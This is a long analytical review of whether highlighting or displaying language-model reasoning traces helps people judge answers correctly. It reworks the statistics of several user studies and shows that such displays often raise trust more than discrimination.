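The examples show why the task is hard. "Let's analyze region" was removable but "Let's compute vectors" was not, and routine calculations and checks appeared in both groups. The instructions probably made it harder. They told Gemini to keep a sentence if later sentences would lose their logical basis without it, but the labels depended on whether the model still got the answer. A model can often fill a logical gap, as the sheep problem illustrates, so many of a careful logician's answers would be marked wrong.

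Classifiers trained on the wording of the steps did moderately better than Gemini, but worse than the activation-based classifiers described earlier, which were at least 80% accurate. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that reading the tokens is unlikely to be enough. But a model computes its activations from those same tokens, and the activation-based classifiers worked about as well with a different model that had only read the trace. The information can therefore be recovered from the text, even if it isn't apparent to a person or to a model that answers in words. A developer who has only the text could run it through an open model and try to classify the steps from that model's activations.

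An accuracy of 80% would not make such a highlighter reliable, though. That figure comes from a test in which half the steps were important. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 80% of important steps and 80% of unimportant ones, but only 2% of steps are important, as with consequential steps. In 1,000 steps, it would mark 16 of the 20 important ones and 196 of the 980 unimportant ones, so only about 7.5% of its 212 marks would be right. Du and colleagues' critics have low precision partly because the steps they look for are rare.

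### Influence, logic and truth

Given the human and machine tests, readers probably can't find the influential steps in a maths trace just by reading it. The tests support each other because they have different weaknesses. The human test used a fragile measure of influence on the next sentence, while the machine test used a much sturdier measure of influence on the answer. But nobody in either test asked people which steps changed the answer, so the claim that people can't tell is still an inference. All the traces were also about mathematics, and influence might be easier or harder to see in a medical or legal answer, where the model weighs considerations instead of calculating.

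Neither test measured whether readers can spot a false step. A person might answer every question about James's sprints wrong and still notice that 25 + 144 is not 159. The tests also did not measure whether marks help readers judge an answer, which researchers have studied in separate experiments with users.

Logical errors should be easier to find from the text alone than influential steps are, because the text contains the evidence. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested whether language models could find such errors by replacing a step at a known position in verified chains of reasoning with one that didn't follow from the steps before it. The models found it substantially harder to locate the broken step than to detect that the chain contained one. They also overrated the completeness of chains after the researchers deleted steps from them. Looking for bad logic is a better-defined task than looking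 for influence, but a highlighter that does so can also mark the wrong step, even when it correctly detects an error in the chain.

### One mark in a 200-step trace

A highlighter that used one of Du and colleagues' critics to mark the top 0.5% of steps would mark one step in a correct trace of 200. At a precision of 0.08 to 0.16, that mark would be right about one time in six to twelve. At a prevalence of 2%, the trace would contain about four consequential steps, and a mark placed at random would be right about one time in 50. The critic does better than chance, but a user would still see a wrong mark on most correct answers, and a single mark can show at most one of the four steps.

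On AMC 23, the mark would be right about one-sixth to one-third of the time. This may be because the critics found contest problems easier than the simpler problems in the other datasets. On incorrect responses, it would be right more than half the time, though often by marking the final answer.

A real product would probably do worse than these figures suggest. Du and colleagues ranked the steps of all the test traces together, so the top 0.5% came from wherever the critic was most confident. A highlighter that had to mark one step in every trace would also mark steps in traces with no consequential step, which are common on easy problems. The critics were also given the correct answer, which a highlighter wouldn't have for questions with unknown answers. Longer reasoning makes the task harder. With thinking mode on, consequential steps are rarer, and the critics' PR-AUC on familiar problems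 was only 0.037 to 0.066.

Suppose the precision does hold at about 0.12 for correct answers and 0.57 for incorrect ones, and the model gets 80% of questions right. About one mark in five would then be right overall (0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.57 ≈ 0.21). A user can't improve on this by trusting only the marks on incorrect answers, because that would require knowing which answers those are.

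## Experiments in which users saw reasoning without highlights

Reasoning text affects readers even without highlights, so if people judge answers better with a highlighted trace than with no trace, the improvement may come from the text itself. Researchers therefore need to know how reasoning alone affects users' judgement, and several teams tested this in 2025 and 2026.

### More trust or better judgement

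Reasoning can make users accept more answers of every kind, or it can help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Both effects can raise verification accuracy, the share of answers that users judge correctly, so it is easy to mistake one for the other. Write R for the share of right answers that users accept and W for the share of wrong answers that they accept. W measures overreliance. If a fraction p of the answers are right, then

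verification accuracy = p × R + (1 − p) × (1 − W).

Suppose a display raises R from 60% to 70% and W from 50% to 60%. The gap between them is still 10 points, so users trust the model more but are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If half the answers are right, accuracy stays at 55%. If 80% are right, accuracy rises from 58% to 64%, because most of the additional answers users accept are right. Experimenters often make half the answers wrong, in which case accuracy rises only if the gap widens.

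### Exam problems that users couldn't solve

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used that design in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. High-school graduates judged a model's answers to eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Most could follow an argument about such a problem but couldn't solve it themselves. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants were paid $3, plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

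The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five displays. One group saw only the answer. Three other groups saw the answer with either DeepSeek-R1's full trace, a short summary of that trace, or an argument for the answer that a different model wrote afterwards. The fifth group saw that model's arguments for and against the answer.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Verification accuracy |
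|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 53.1% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 57.5% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", raising acceptance whether or not the answer is right. Their figures don't support this for traces, which raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. Palod and colleagues also conclude that only the two-sided display genuinely improved discrimination, but the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers was practically the same with the trace.

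False trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was 41.9% with the trace and 47.3% with the answer alone, yet they say that traces increased it. They attribute the high rate with the answer alone to participants' limited knowledge. That doesn't explain the difference, because they recruited all five groups in the same way.

The evidence for traces is also weak. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so each acceptance rate is uncertain by about 10 points either way. A simple test that treats all the judgements as independent gives p ≈ 0.03 for the trace's effect on right answers and p ≈ 0.14 for its effect on verification accuracy. These p-values are somewhat too low, because each person made eight judgements, which are therefore not fully independent. Half of the problems were also the same for everyone, so two wrong answers account for half of all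 the judgements of wrong answers.

### Arguments for and against the answer

The benefit of the two-sided display is clearest in comparison with the one-sided argument. Adding the case against the answer reduced acceptance of wrong answers from 58.0% to 46.9% (p = 0.017), but it also reduced acceptance of right answers by about six points. People made more correct judgements overall with the two-sided display than with the answer alone (p = 0.032).

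However, acceptance was about seven points lower with the two-sided display than with the trace, for both right and wrong answers. If those estimates are right, the two-sided display made people more cautious than the trace did, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The difference for wrong answers could also be due to chance (p = 0.139). Reliably detecting a true difference of that size would take nearly 800 wrong answers per group, about eight times as many as each group had.

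Extra caution is more useful when a wrong answer has serious consequences, and less useful when the model is usually right. If a model got 80% of its answers right, a user who accepted every answer would have a verification accuracy of 80%. If the acceptance rates stayed the same for that model, accuracy would be about 69% with the trace, 65% with the two-sided display and 58% with the answer alone.

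A published example suggests why the display might mainly encourage caution. The model had solved an integral correctly, and the case against its answer listed mistakes it could have made, such as getting a sign wrong, without identifying an actual one. A model can write such a list about almost any answer. The display might work better if it pointed to an actual mistake, but the model would have to be able to find one.

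### Traces that seem helpful

After each judgement, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments and 56.5% of the traces. But a different model wrote the one-sided arguments, having seen only the question and the answer, so readers' sense that they understand is poor evidence that they have learned how the original model worked.

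Traces that people called helpful also went with much more acceptance, 86.7% against 35.6% for the others. The published percentages are detailed enough to recover the counts behind them:

| How participants rated the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 | 43 of 51 |
| Not helpful | 20 of 38 | 11 of 49 |

When participants found a trace helpful, they accepted wrong answers almost as often as right ones. They told right answers from wrong ones almost entirely when they found the trace unhelpful. Participants rated the trace after judging the answer, so having just accepted an answer may have made them more inclined to say that the trace made sense. The result therefore doesn't show that helpful-looking traces cause overreliance. Whatever the cause, a developer who chooses a display by asking users whether it helped could easily choose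 one that leads them to accept wrong answers.

### Explanations of factual answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment with similarly one-sided arguments. The researchers gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI system, and half of these answers were wrong. Some responses included a one-paragraph explanation, links to sources, or both. The researchers generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it wasn't.

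| Response | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The gaps are negative because of the choice of questions. Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so the wrong answers often sounded more plausible than the correct ones.

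Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11.0 points and with wrong answers by 4.6. In the exam study, the one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by 3.8. The results are similar even though the questions were very different, which suggests that a fluent argument for an answer mostly makes users trust it more, though it may also help them slightly in telling right answers from wrong ones. That second effect is uncertain because Kim and colleagues don't report that the increase in agreement differed reliably between right and wrong answers.

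Explanations also made people less curious. Without explanations or sources, participants wanted to ask a follow-up question about 65.3% of the wrong answers. With an explanation, that fell to 27.6%, about the same as for right answers.

Sources helped participants tell correct answers from incorrect ones more than explanations did, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When the answer was wrong, participants who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Those who clicked may already have been more careful. The sources were also real and mostly accurate, which users can't count on elsewhere.

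Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the one about Brazil, for example, the answer was yes, but the populations given were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts about half the continent's people in Brazil. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The researchers didn't plant these contradictions, so the difference could be partly due to the three questions themselves. Kim and colleagues suggest detecting such contradictions automatically and highlighting them. This seems one of the more promising uses of highlights, because readers can check a contradiction without outside knowledge.

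### Planted errors

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in a model's reasoning to see how many readers would notice. They took 400 moral scenarios, each with an image and a short text, and had the model judge whether the behaviour was acceptable. They then left the reasoning unchanged, removed an important premise, or added a contradiction or an invented detail. Each of 800 participants saw one example, said whether the reasoning contained an error, and rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

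| Reasoning | Said there was an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing premise | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers can therefore find many errors in unmarked text, at least when someone asks them to look. Missing premises are harder to find, and also hard to highlight because there are no words to mark. Park and colleagues found omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of the reasoning that six models produced for such scenarios. But they acknowledge that a moral argument may leave something out just because it is too obvious to mention. A reader who doesn't object to an omission hasn't necessarily missed anything.

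Among people who saw flawed reasoning, those who reported an error gave an average trust rating of 1.99. Those who reported none gave 3.12, close to the rating for clean reasoning. Missing the error may have left their trust intact, but people may also search harder for errors when they dislike a verdict. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, found that users did much better on arithmetic, factual and logic questions. The study showed 50 participants GPT-5's reasoning in six formats. With a plain chain of thought, participants identified the step containing a planted error 95.5% of the time and reported an error in only 7.7% of correct traces. With a format that first lays out a plan and then carries it out, those rates were 57.1% and 19.2%, although slightly more participants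 named it as their favourite.

Those traces averaged about four steps, so participants had few places to look for an error. Each participant also saw the same problem in all six formats, with errors in only some of them, and could notice where one version disagreed with the rest. That probably made errors easier to find than they would be for a user with a single trace. The comparison between formats is also rough, because each person made only one judgement per format.

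The same study asked people which step led most directly to the answer, and they agreed only modestly. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the six formats and was 0.30 for the plain chain of thought. So people who are good at finding a false step in a short trace may still disagree about which step is key, and a highlight on "the key step" will look wrong to many of them.

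### Confident wording

Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning with words such as "possibly" or "definitely". People reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged examples, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones, while agreement and trust hardly changed. The researchers conclude that a confident tone makes people scrutinize the reasoning less.

That is plausible, but the averages appear to include clean reasoning, where a report of an error is a false alarm. People reported errors in about 58% of the flawed examples, well above all three averages for tone. If confident wording reduced false alarms as much as correct reports, it made readers less inclined to report errors without changing their ability to tell good reasoning from bad.

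In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that certainty did change what people accepted. Their 68 participants checked factual answers, each followed by step-by-step reasoning. People accepted 96% of the answers when the reasoning ended with a sentence expressing certainty, 91% when it had no such sentence, and 84% when the final sentence expressed doubt. A closing sentence is a much more obvious cue than scattered adverbs. Each person also saw all three versions, which made the contrast easy to notice, whereas participants in the moral study saw only one tone.

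Flawed reasoning also lowered acceptance, from 94% to 86%, but rejecting an answer because of a flawed step can be a mistake. In the example that Sun and colleagues give, the reasoning first places Miami in California, yet the model correctly answers that the city isn't on the West Coast. The false sum of 159 in the flower-bed trace is another error that didn't make the answer wrong. A highlight that correctly marks such an error could lead more users to reject a correct answer.

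### Solving problems with a trace on the screen

People often use a model to help them solve a problem, which is a different task from judging a finished answer. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people solve ten logic problems like those used in American law-school admissions. Participants could use a chatbot as they worked. The models themselves got five of the ten problems right.

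| Chatbot display | Problems solved | Participants' own estimate | Trust in the AI (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 |
| Full trace | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 |

The comparison between summaries and answers alone is the cleaner one because both groups used GPT-5. Summaries raised trust but left scores unchanged, so they don't appear to have improved users' judgement.

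Participants who saw the full trace scored lower, but it isn't clear that the trace caused this. They used gpt-oss-20b instead of GPT-5, because GPT-5's full reasoning isn't available. The researchers matched the two models' answers on the ten problems, but participants could also ask follow-up questions, which the smaller model may have handled less well. The full-trace group also had to press a button to see the answer. The button was meant to encourage them to think first, but 35.3% of them described using the chatbot as their main source of answers, compared with 27.5% of those who saw summaries.

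Every group greatly overestimated its score. On a 100-point scale, people were only about five to seven points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, and the display didn't reliably change this gap. Reading the reasoning evidently didn't help them recognise which problems they had got wrong.

A related danger arises when the user knows something that the model doesn't. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) tested this with 752 people acting as hiring managers, who saw no reasoning, a brief version or an extensive one. Seeing the reasoning increased people's trust in the AI but made them use less of the knowledge that only they had. This is harmful if that knowledge would have exposed a mistake.

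### Why the results differ

Across the studies, seeing reasoning tends to make people trust a model more. Results are mixed on whether it helps them judge the model's answers, and differences in expertise are one likely reason. In the exam study, participants who said they knew the answer immediately judged the model's answer correctly 80.0% of the time with the answer alone and 63.6% with the trace. When participants said they couldn't solve the problem, they were right 46.7% of the time with the answer alone and 58.9% with the trace. These figures are only suggestive, because each display had only about 200 judgements, split across three levels of familiarity. Still, someone who already knows the answer plausibly gains little from reading a long argument for a different one.

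The studies also showed users different kinds of text. A trace that a model writes before answering may contain doubts, failed attempts and rechecking, from which readers can tell that the model had difficulty. The explanations in the factual study contained few of these signs because ChatGPT wrote them to defend a fixed answer. This could explain why the raw trace didn't change how often users accepted wrong answers, while one-sided arguments seemed to make them accept more, although the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

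Participants' incentives also differed between experiments. Palod and colleagues paid for each correct judgement, whereas Kim and colleagues paid everyone the same. Fernandes and colleagues promised a bonus for accurately estimating one's own score, so participants earned no more for solving more problems. Payment could matter because people with a reason to check may use a trace as evidence rather than as reassurance that lets them finish. This is a guess, since none of the experiments compared different payments.

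It is also unclear whether users should see reasoning automatically or ask for it. In *Explanation Provision Strategies in LLM-based Data Assistants*, Sîrbu, Schelhorn and Gnewuch (2025) tested 96 people on data analysis and found that explanations on request caused less unnecessary mental effort than automatic ones. Lower effort was associated with more trust and better performance. Sun and colleagues found no significant difference between showing reasoning at once, after a delay or on request, but with only about 23 people per version, they could have detected only large effects.

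The most useful test of highlights compares a highlighted trace with the same trace unmarked. In the exam study, verification accuracy was about seven points higher with the plain trace than with the answer alone, so a highlighted trace could show the same improvement even if the highlights did nothing. Overall accuracy is also not enough by itself. It was almost identical for the trace and the two-sided arguments, and only the separate figures for right and wrong answers showed that people were more cautious with one than with the other.

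## Experiments in which users checked highlighted reasoning

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) compared people who read highlighted reasoning with people who read the same text without highlights. HoT, short for Highlighted Chain of Thought, is a way of prompting a model to highlight its own reasoning. The model first repeats the question, tagging the facts it selects as important. It then writes its reasoning and tags the phrases that refer back to those facts. A program turns the tags into colours, so a number in the question has the same colour when it reappears in the reasoning.

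### What the colours show

The model learns this format from eight worked examples in the prompt. The researchers tagged 15 examples by hand, counting a phrase as a key fact if the question could not be answered without it. GPT-4o then tagged the examples for each dataset, using these 15 as a guide.

People applied that rule by judgement, and only to the 15 examples, although it resembles the deletion experiments described earlier. When the model answers a new question, it generates the tags as it writes, and nobody deletes a fact or runs rollouts to see whether the answer changes. The colours therefore show which parts of the reasoning refer to the question, not which parts determined the answer.

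In the flower-bed trace, the highlights would link the 5 m and 12 m in the question to the steps that use them. The $4 price would stay uncoloured because it isn't in the question, and so would the false sum of 159. A careful reader could take an uncoloured number as a warning that the model supplied it, but would have to notice that the colour was missing.

Tagging also raised accuracy on arithmetic problems by an average of 2.6 percentage points across five models. To measure the effect on readers separately, Nguyen and colleagues removed the tags from highlighted responses for one group in their user study, so both groups read the same words.

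### Faster checking, more wrong answers accepted

The study used 120 responses, half of them wrong. Half of the 120 answered grade-school word problems, and the other half answered questions about a passage. The researchers randomly assigned 63 students to see either highlighted or unmarked responses, and each student judged ten. Students had two minutes per response and could not use scratch paper or outside sources.

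| Display | Average time | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | Accuracy with half the answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 62.4 seconds | 78.8% | 27.8% | 51.0 points | 75.5% |
| Highlighted | 47.3 seconds | 84.5% | 45.2% | 39.3 points | 69.7% |

Students with highlights were about 24% faster and accepted more of the right answers. But they rejected only 54.8% of the wrong answers, compared with 72.2% for students without highlights. They may have been faster because they checked less, so the time saved is not clearly a benefit.

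Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such judgements, separates how well people tell right answers from wrong ones from how ready they are to accept any answer. As before, R is the share of right answers accepted and W the share of wrong ones. Each rate is converted to a z-score, its position on a standard bell curve. Then

d′ = z(R) − z(W)

c = −[z(R) + z(W)] / 2.

A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means greater readiness to accept. The published averages give

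unmarked: d′ = 0.800 − (−0.589) ≈ 1.39, c ≈ −0.11

highlighted: d′ = 1.014 − (−0.121) ≈ 1.14, c ≈ −0.45.

Students with highlights were more willing to accept answers and worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. They accepted 84.5% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones. If only their willingness to accept answers had changed, they would have accepted about 35% of wrong answers at that same rate for right ones.

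The first of these two effects has better support than the second. Individual scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 20 to 30 points, partly because each student judged only about five right and five wrong answers. Nguyen and colleagues report no significance tests. A rough calculation that assumes two groups of about equal size gives p ≈ 0.01 for the increase in wrong answers accepted and p ≈ 0.37 for the increase in right ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates also narrowed, with p ≈ 0.2 if each student's two scores are independent, so the decline in students' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones could be due to chance.

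The results may also have been affected by timeouts, because the researchers counted a response as a judgement that the answer was wrong when a student ran out of time. This would have made the slower, unmarked group look better on wrong answers and worse on right ones, which is the pattern they found. If 7% of the unmarked responses timed out and none of the highlighted ones did, the unmarked group would have accepted about 85% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones without the timeouts. The benefit of highlights on right answers would then disappear, but most of the harm on wrong answers would remain.

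### When highlights would raise overall accuracy

Highlights raised accuracy on right answers by 5.66 points and lowered it on wrong ones by 17.38. If the model is right with probability p, they raise overall accuracy only when

5.66 × p > 17.38 × (1 − p),

which means p > 17.38 / 23.04 ≈ 0.754. The model has to be right more than about 75% of the time.

| Model's accuracy | Users' accuracy, unmarked | Users' accuracy, highlighted | Accepting every answer |
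|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.5% | 69.7% | 50% |
| 75% | 77.2% | 77.1% | 75% |
| 90% | 78.2% | 81.5% | 90% |
| 95% | 78.5% | 83.0% | 95% |

The last column makes the benefit look much less impressive. When the model is right more than about 78% of the time, a person who accepts every answer without reading it is more accurate than either group. The group with highlights is more accurate than both the other group and a person who accepts everything only when the model's accuracy is between about 75% and 78%.

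The break-even point is also very uncertain because it depends on the small gain on right answers. If the true gain were 12 points, the break-even point would be about 59%. If there were no gain, highlights would lower accuracy for any model that sometimes gives wrong answers.

People check answers mainly to catch the wrong ones, and an accepted error often costs more than a needless second look. If accepting a wrong answer is k times as costly as rejecting a right one, the condition becomes

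5.66 × p > k × 17.38 × (1 − p).

Highlights reduce the overall loss only if the model is right more than about 94% of the time when k = 5, or about 97% when k = 10. For a gardener ordering fencing, k might be close to 1, since a wrong total only means a second trip to the shop, but it would be far higher for a drug dose.

Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would raise users' accuracy by an average of 3.3 points across 17 datasets, most of which the models answer with at least 80% accuracy. But this estimate also includes the improvement in the model's own answers. On a set of algebra problems, for example, tagging raised one model's accuracy from 81.4% to 96.1%, and users' estimated accuracy rose by 5.8 points. If the model's accuracy had stayed at 81.4%, the estimated gain for users would have been about 1.4 points. On questions about spatial relations, which were harder for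 the models, they estimate that highlights would lower users' accuracy by an average of 2.2 points.

### Errors outside the highlights

The study includes four examples of wrong answers that users accepted when shown highlights. In one, fog takes 241 minutes to cover each 5 miles of a city 85 miles across. The model correctly found that 85 miles contains 17 5-mile stretches, but then gave 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097. A reader could follow the coloured numbers from the question into the reasoning and find that they all matched, even though the multiplication was wrong.

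Another problem is to find how much more money Arash needs for a music festival that costs 420. He has 90, and a youth club will pay a fifth of the cost, which is 84. The model calculated the 84 but didn't subtract it, so it answered 330 instead of 246. It had highlighted the right facts here too, but it couldn't highlight the step it had left out.

In the third example, the model counted all the regions that a Bavarian uprising reached, when the question was only about where it started. The fourth example is the only one with an error in the highlights themselves. The model counted only two of a kicker's three field goals and did not highlight the one it missed. A reader who checked only the coloured phrases would have made the same mistake.

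The colours only help readers check whether the model copied its facts from the question. If readers take them as evidence that the whole answer is sound, they will miss errors in arithmetic and logic. That may be why highlights made people more likely to accept wrong answers, but four examples are too few to establish this. Nguyen and colleagues also asked language models to check answers with and without tags. The results were mixed, and some models, like the students, rejected fewer wrong answers with tags.

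### Interactive reasoning and error detection

A second experiment found that people caught *more* errors with coloured reasoning. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) analysed results from 125 students, who each checked ten solutions to grade-school word problems in one of four formats. The solutions had four to seven steps, and students had no time limit. They judged whether each solution was correct and, if they thought it wasn't, named the step with the error.

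One format was ordinary text. The other three were interactive and showed the reasoning as text, as lines of simplified computer code, or as a graph with arrows connecting the quantities. All three put the problem and a short summary in a panel beside the solution, gave each variable its own colour throughout, and had buttons for moving through the steps.

| Format | Verification accuracy | Found the faulty step | Average time |
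|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Nine of the ten solutions each student checked contained an error. A student who rejected all ten without reading them would have scored 90%, better than the average in any format. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and explain that they wanted to include nine types of error without tiring the students. But with only one correct solution per student, the study could hardly measure how often students rejected correct solutions. Each format had only about 31 judgements of correct solutions, so an acceptance rate of 80% would be uncertain by about 14 points either way.

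The published figures do allow some limits on how many errors people caught. If A is verification accuracy and R is the share of correct solutions accepted, then

share of flawed solutions rejected = (A − 0.1 × R) / 0.9.

Since R must be between 0 and 1, readers of ordinary text rejected between 70.6% and 81.7% of the flawed solutions, and readers of the graph rejected between 84.0% and 95.1%. The graph group therefore caught more errors on average, however it judged the correct solutions. The range for interactive text is 78.4% to 89.6%, which overlaps with the range for ordinary text.

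General suspicion can't easily explain why accuracy at finding the faulty step rose from 66.1% to 85.2%, because a person who rejected everything and picked a step at random would be right only 14% to 25% of the time. The higher rejection rate is weaker evidence, since it might mean only that the graph made people more suspicious.

The new formats may have improved error detection while also causing more false alarms. In the experiment by Lim and colleagues, a format that divides a problem into smaller questions did both, compared with some of the other formats. Participants found the planted error in 90.5% of flawed traces, but reported an error in 20.8% of correct ones, compared with 7.7% for a plain chain of thought. More participants chose it as the best format for locating errors than chose any other. The difference in false alarms is weak evidence because the percentages probably represent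 only five out of 24 traces and two out of 26, but it shows why an experiment needs enough correct answers to measure false alarms.

### Separating colour from the rest of the interface

All three interactive formats had colour, two panels, a summary and control buttons. No group saw only the colour or only the new layout, so the benefit could have come from going through the solution one step at a time, or from having the problem next to the reasoning, rather than from the colour.

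Of the three interactive formats, interactive text is the closest to highlighted reasoning, and it had the smallest gain in accuracy, at 7.1 points. The differences between the formats were not statistically significant, so they don't show that a graph works better than coloured text. Between 74% and 85% of the students in each interactive group rated the colours neutral or positive. This is weak evidence that the colours helped, because it relies on the students' own opinions and the percentages include neutral ratings.

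Zhou and colleagues report the same result, H(3) = 13.12 and p = 0.004, for verification accuracy, finding the faulty step and response time. They used a Kruskal–Wallis test for each, which compares several groups by ranking their scores. Three different outcomes are very unlikely to produce the same statistic, so at least two of the results are probably misprints. No two formats differed significantly in response time.

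The separate comparisons with ordinary text have different statistics for each outcome. The graph's advantage in accuracy has p = 0.003, but the advantage of interactive text has p = 0.047, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. One reported value for finding the faulty step is U = 300.8, but U can only be a multiple of 0.5. The averages are still informative, but the statistical significance of the smaller differences is doubtful until someone checks the data.

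Zhou and colleagues also found no significant difference between formats for any single type of error, but they concluded that the benefits extend across error types. Each person saw only one error of each type, so the study was too small to show whether they do.

*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) later made a cleaner comparison by producing text and graph versions of a model's explanation from the same underlying argument and testing them on 204 people. The graph improved trust calibration (how well people's reliance on the model matched its correctness) on verbal problems but worsened it on visual ones. This fits the benefit that Zhou and colleagues found on word problems, but suggests it wouldn't extend to every kind of task. For each kind of problem, people preferred the format that led to worse calibration.

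### Why one experiment found harm and the other a benefit

Adding colour had opposite effects in the two experiments, although students reading plain text performed similarly in both. They rejected 72.2% of the wrong answers in the first and somewhere between 70.6% and 81.7% in the second.

The different proportions of wrong answers don't explain this by themselves. If only one in ten answers had been right in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, and people had judged them in the same way, highlights would have looked even more harmful, with overall accuracy falling from 72.9% without them to 57.8% with them.

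But people's behaviour probably depends on how many errors they find. A student who has caught mistakes in the first four solutions will expect one in the fifth. Having to name the faulty step also encourages people to read every line, whereas those who only have to choose "correct" or "incorrect" can stop as soon as an answer looks plausible. Earlier experiments also found that readers can catch many errors when asked to look for them.

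The interfaces probably also encouraged different ways of reading. Highlights make it easy to skim from one coloured phrase to the next, particularly with a two-minute limit, whereas buttons that reveal one step at a time make skimming harder. The times are consistent with this explanation. Students with highlights spent 24% less time and caught fewer errors, while students with interactive text spent only about 8% less time than readers of ordinary text and found the faulty step more often.

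The studies also used different kinds of error. Nguyen and colleagues used mistakes that models had made themselves, including misreadings of the question, while Zhou and colleagues used a dataset in which other researchers had planted errors in correct solutions. A planted error may be easier to spot because it contradicts the steps around it, whereas the steps that follow a misreading can be consistent with each other and still lead to a wrong answer.

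No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so any of them could be responsible. The first experiment is closer to ordinary chatbot use, where users are often in a hurry, nobody asks them to name a faulty step, and most answers are right. The second is closer to the work of a teacher or auditor who expects mistakes and has time to look for them.

### Highlights based on measured influence

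Neither experiment highlighted the steps with the most influence on the answer, as measured by rollouts. Searches of research preprints up to late 2026 found no experiment that showed users such highlights and then tested their judgement. One may exist in the literature on human–computer interaction, which the searches did not fully cover. There is no known direct evidence that these highlights help or harm users.

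The closest study is in *GPO* (2025), a paper on training models with the critical steps of their reasoning. Fifty students read reasoning for five problems and chose the most critical step from four options. One option was the step the training method had picked, and the other three were random steps. The students chose the method's step 44%, 68%, 88%, 76% and 56% of the time on the five problems. The average was 66%, compared with 25% for guessing.

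This looks far better than the 29% in the experiment by Levy and colleagues, in which the right option was sometimes a filler sentence. But random steps are easy to rule out if they are obviously routine, and five problems is a very small sample. The students also chose the steps themselves and never judged an answer with the critical step marked. If people would pick out the same step anyway, highlighting it might save them time without giving them much new information.

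Other highlighters choose passages from the text alone. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs a model to mark every "semantically pivotal" passage in an answer. In an answer about how cells break down glucose, the marks cover the conclusion, "B: Glycolysis", and phrases describing the mechanism. These passages are sensible choices for a summary, but the earlier tests of readers showed that how important a passage seems is a poor guide to how much it influences the answer.

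Conklin and North (2026), in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, propose ranking steps by a different standard:

S(v) = U(v) × D(v).

U(v) is how uncertain step v is, and D(v) is how much depends on it. Rollouts can miss the $4 price in the flower-bed trace, but the formula would rank it high because the price might be out of date and the total depends on it. Conklin and North call the formula a "design hypothesis" and plan to compare it with ranking by uncertainty or consequences alone. They warn that dependencies inferred from the text don't prove causal influence.

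The measure used to choose highlights seems to affect how much they help users. Conklin and North cite a code completion experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which highlighting the tokens to which the model assigned low probability helped programmers less than highlighting the tokens they were likely to edit. Code is easier to test than an argument, but the result suggests that highlights should be chosen to suit the reader's task, not just for ease of measurement.

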